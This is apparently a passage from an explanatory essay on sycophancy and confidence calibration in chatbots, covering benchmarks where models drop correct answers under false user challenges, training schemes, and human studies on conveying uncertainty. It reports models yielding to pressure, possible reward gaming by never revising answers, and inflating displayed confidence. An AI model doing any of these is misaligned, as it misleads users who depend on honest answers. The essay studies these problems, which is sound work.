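Recent models still often give in when a user wrongly disputes a correct answer. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave models a student's correct solution to an engineering problem and a question in which the student asserted that it was wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 95.5% of the problems itself, but it got only 78.0% right when faced with the student's false claim. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 92.0% to 70.5%.

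Rewarding a model for giving the right answer after a challenge could train it to keep its first answer whether or not that answer is right. If 90% of its first answers are right, changing answers raises its score only if it corrects wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it abandons right ones. Always keeping the first answer is a simpler way to score well. Developers could remove this bias by starting half of the training conversations with a wrong answer.

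The challenges would also need to include both good and bad evidence. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) separately counts changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Its challenges contain made-up support, including a fake academic citation. When the model's first answer is wrong, the fake support favours the right answer, so a model that accepts it becomes more accurate. But rewarding that change could teach the model to accept any citation that looks convincing.

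*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach, aimed at separating pressure from evidence without retraining the model. It uses the model's own judgements to find the words in a conversation that express pressure and those that carry relevant information, then reduces the model's attention to the pressure and increases its attention to the information. "I'm certain you're wrong" should then have little influence on a chatbot's canning advice, while a passage from a canning guide should have more. The method depends on the model's ability to tell pressure from relevant information.

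Suppressing sycophancy too broadly could make a model keep its wrong answers as well as its right ones. *Room to Reconsider* found that giving way to users and self-correction are partly linked, at least in short replies, so weakening the internal signal for giving way could also reduce self-correction.

Developers could instead train a model to respond to a challenge that offers no new evidence by solving the problem again, without relying on its earlier answer, and stating its confidence. Every reply, including restatements, could be checked against an answer key and given a Brier score. If the chance of being right is still 60%, raising the stated confidence from 60% to 80% would increase the average penalty from 0.24 to 0.28, so the scoring would discourage the model from sounding surer each time. There seems to be no published test of combining re-solving with this scoring. The training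 also wouldn't correct an error that the model makes every time it works through the question, because that would take outside evidence.

### Does better calibration change what people do?

Users benefit from a model's calibration only if the model conveys its confidence in a form they can use. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information fails to reach users. Their 301 American participants each read 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal probabilities for those answers, which participants couldn't see.

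When one answer was right and another wrong, the models' internal probabilities favoured the right one 75% to 78% of the time. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations favoured the right one about 59% to 60% of the time, slightly better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

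Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence, such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". To simulate a model that expresses its confidence accurately, they analysed only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability. In these cases, participants' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy, and participants were better at recognising wrong answers.

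However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right only 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Honest wording showed them that an answer was doubtful but not which answer was right. But if the chatbot writes that it isn't sure a boiling-water bath is safe, the gardener can leave the jars empty until she has looked in a canning guide.

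People may also fail to act on accurate numbers. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) showed 150 people forecasts of rain and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Another 175 people decided whether to approve loans after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Some groups saw the prediction program's original probabilities, and others saw its probabilities after calibration. Calibration made almost no difference to how closely people's decisions followed the predictions, or to how much people trusted the predictions.

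Calibration may still be useful. The prediction program's calibration error was only 0.09 for rain and 0.06 for loans before the correction, so there was little to improve. Correcting a chatbot with an error of 0.37 could have a much larger effect. The program also gave its forecasts only as numbers, without a chatbot's explanations.

Decisions followed the predictions more closely when Nizri and colleagues also adjusted the numbers for how people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. The researchers used the formula

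*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

where *p* is the displayed probability, *w*(*p*) is how likely it feels, and γ is 0.71. A displayed 90% then feels like about 79%, and a displayed 10% like about 17%. To make people respond as if the probability were 80%, the program would display roughly 90%.

This correction would be risky in a chatbot because it would overstate confidence in the answers people are already most inclined to accept, misleading anyone who took the number literally. Following predictions more closely also doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions, especially when the chatbot is wrong.

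None of these experiments repeated an answer. Researchers could have a chatbot give the same false answer one, three or five times. Some participants would see "I'm about 60% sure" in every reply, and others would see no statement of confidence. If the statement works, participants who see it should stay about 60% confident in the answer however often they read it.
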